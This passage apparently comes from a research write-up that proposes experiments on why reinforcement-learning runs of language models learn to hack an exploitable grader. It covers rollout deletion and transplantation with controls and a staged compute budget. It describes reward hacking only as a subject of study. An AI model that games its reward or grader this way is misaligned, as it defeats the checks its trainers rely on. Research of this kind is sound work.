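The result also depends on which sources of randomness the continuations redraw. If they keep the original prompt order and change only the sampling, any effect of the order is treated as fixed from the beginning. Comparing them with continuations that also reshuffle the remaining prompts shows how much the order of those prompts still matters.

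Predicting the outcome from measurements of the checkpoint would take much less compute, but Truong's results suggest that such predictions may not carry over between runs. Truong tripled the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, for 200 steps and measured how this changed the test loss after 500 steps. The response varied much less between continuations of the same checkpoint than between checkpoints. Fifteen measurements of the network and its optimizer helped to predict the response within a run. When Truong used them to match checkpoints from different runs, they appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests did at least as well.

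### Deleting and transplanting rollouts

Branching may show that the chance of hacking jumps around the time of the first rewarded exploits. To test whether those exploits caused the jump, researchers can start new continuations just before it and delete the exploits from the training data.

How the experimenters delete exploits affects what the policy learns. In a group of sixteen responses where the exploit is the only success, each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If the trainer only sets the exploit's advantage to zero, the update still makes the failed responses less likely. Removing the exploit and recalculating the advantages is cleaner, because the fifteen remaining rewards are equal and the group then has no effect on the update.

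Any small change to the weights can redirect a run, so a single run that stops hacking after researchers delete the exploits is weak evidence that the exploits caused the hacking. Researchers need to compare a set of continuations without the exploits to a control set in which they delete the same number of honest successes with similar advantages. If hacking becomes rarer only in the first set, the decrease came from removing the exploits specifically.

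Deleting the first rewarded exploits may only delay hacking. In the simple growth model, a policy that loses its first seven has to find another seven at the original exposure of 0.23 per step, which takes about 30 steps. A run that would have started hacking at step 90 would instead start at about step 120, and a researcher who stopped the run at step 100 would wrongly conclude that the deletion had prevented hacking.

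Deng and colleagues rank problems by how strongly they spread hacking. If the ranking is right, deleting exploits on the top-ranked problems should delay hacking more than deleting the same number on low-ranked ones.

Transplanting rollouts from one run into others tests whether those rollouts are enough to cause hacking. Suppose two continuations start from the same checkpoint and only one learns the exploit. Researchers can use its first batch for the first update in ten new continuations from that checkpoint, then let each sample fresh rollouts. Ten control continuations get the first batch of the run that didn't hack. The transplanted data isn't stale, because both batches were sampled from the checkpoint's weights. Later batches come from weights that have already diverged, so transplanting several in a row would require importance weights.

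A whole batch contains both prompts and responses. To separate their effects, researchers can keep the prompts and generate new responses. If the chance of hacking stays high, the choice of prompts mattered, and if it returns to the control level, the sampled responses did. Transplanting only the exploits into an ordinary batch would narrow the cause further.

Researchers can also replace part of the system, as Zhong and colleagues did with the rollout engine. Repeating their comparison with several seeds on a task with an exploitable grader would show whether training-inference mismatch changes how often runs learn to hack.

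### A staged protocol

The experiments that need the least compute should come first, because their results can make the others unnecessary. The compute figures below are in full training runs, so a continuation from the halfway point counts as half a run.

| Stage | Cost | What the result would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run one job twice with every source fixed | 2 | If the weights differ, an uncontrolled source remains and needs fixing first |
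| 2. Vary all sources in 20 runs | 20 | If every run hacks or none does, chance has little influence on whether this recipe leads to hacking, though it may still affect the timing |
| 3. Fix every seed but use ordinary GPU kernels | 10 | If outcomes vary as much as in stage 2, rounding alone is enough to change them |
| 4. Cross 8 prompt orders with 8 sampling seeds | 64 | A large order effect means that some orders are risky under most seeds, and a large interaction means that the risk lies in particular combinations |
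| 5. Add one continuation at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each stage 2 run | 40 | The outcome is settled where the correlation between continuations rises |
| 6. Delete and transplant rollouts at about 30% of the run, with controls | 28 | If only the real interventions change the hacking rate, those rollouts helped to cause it. If the controls change it equally, any disturbance would do |

Stage 6 has four groups of ten continuations. Its compute estimate assumes that stage 5 will place the decision about 30% of the way through the run. Stages 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 use repeatable software.

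The whole programme requires about 164 runs. If each run uses as much compute as the average run by Deng and colleagues, the total is about 4,500 GPU hours, or roughly 6,000 if repeatable kernels make the runs a third slower. Researchers with less compute could do only stages 1, 2 and 5, which require 62 runs. They would learn how often the recipe leads to hacking and roughly when the outcome is settled, but not which source of randomness determines it.

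If all 20 runs in stage 2 hack, the true hacking rate is probably above 86%, and it makes more sense to study when runs start hacking. If none do, the rate is probably below 14%. Researchers can then raise the exploit's exposure until some runs hack and others don't, but the sources of randomness that matter at the higher exposure may differ from those in the original job.
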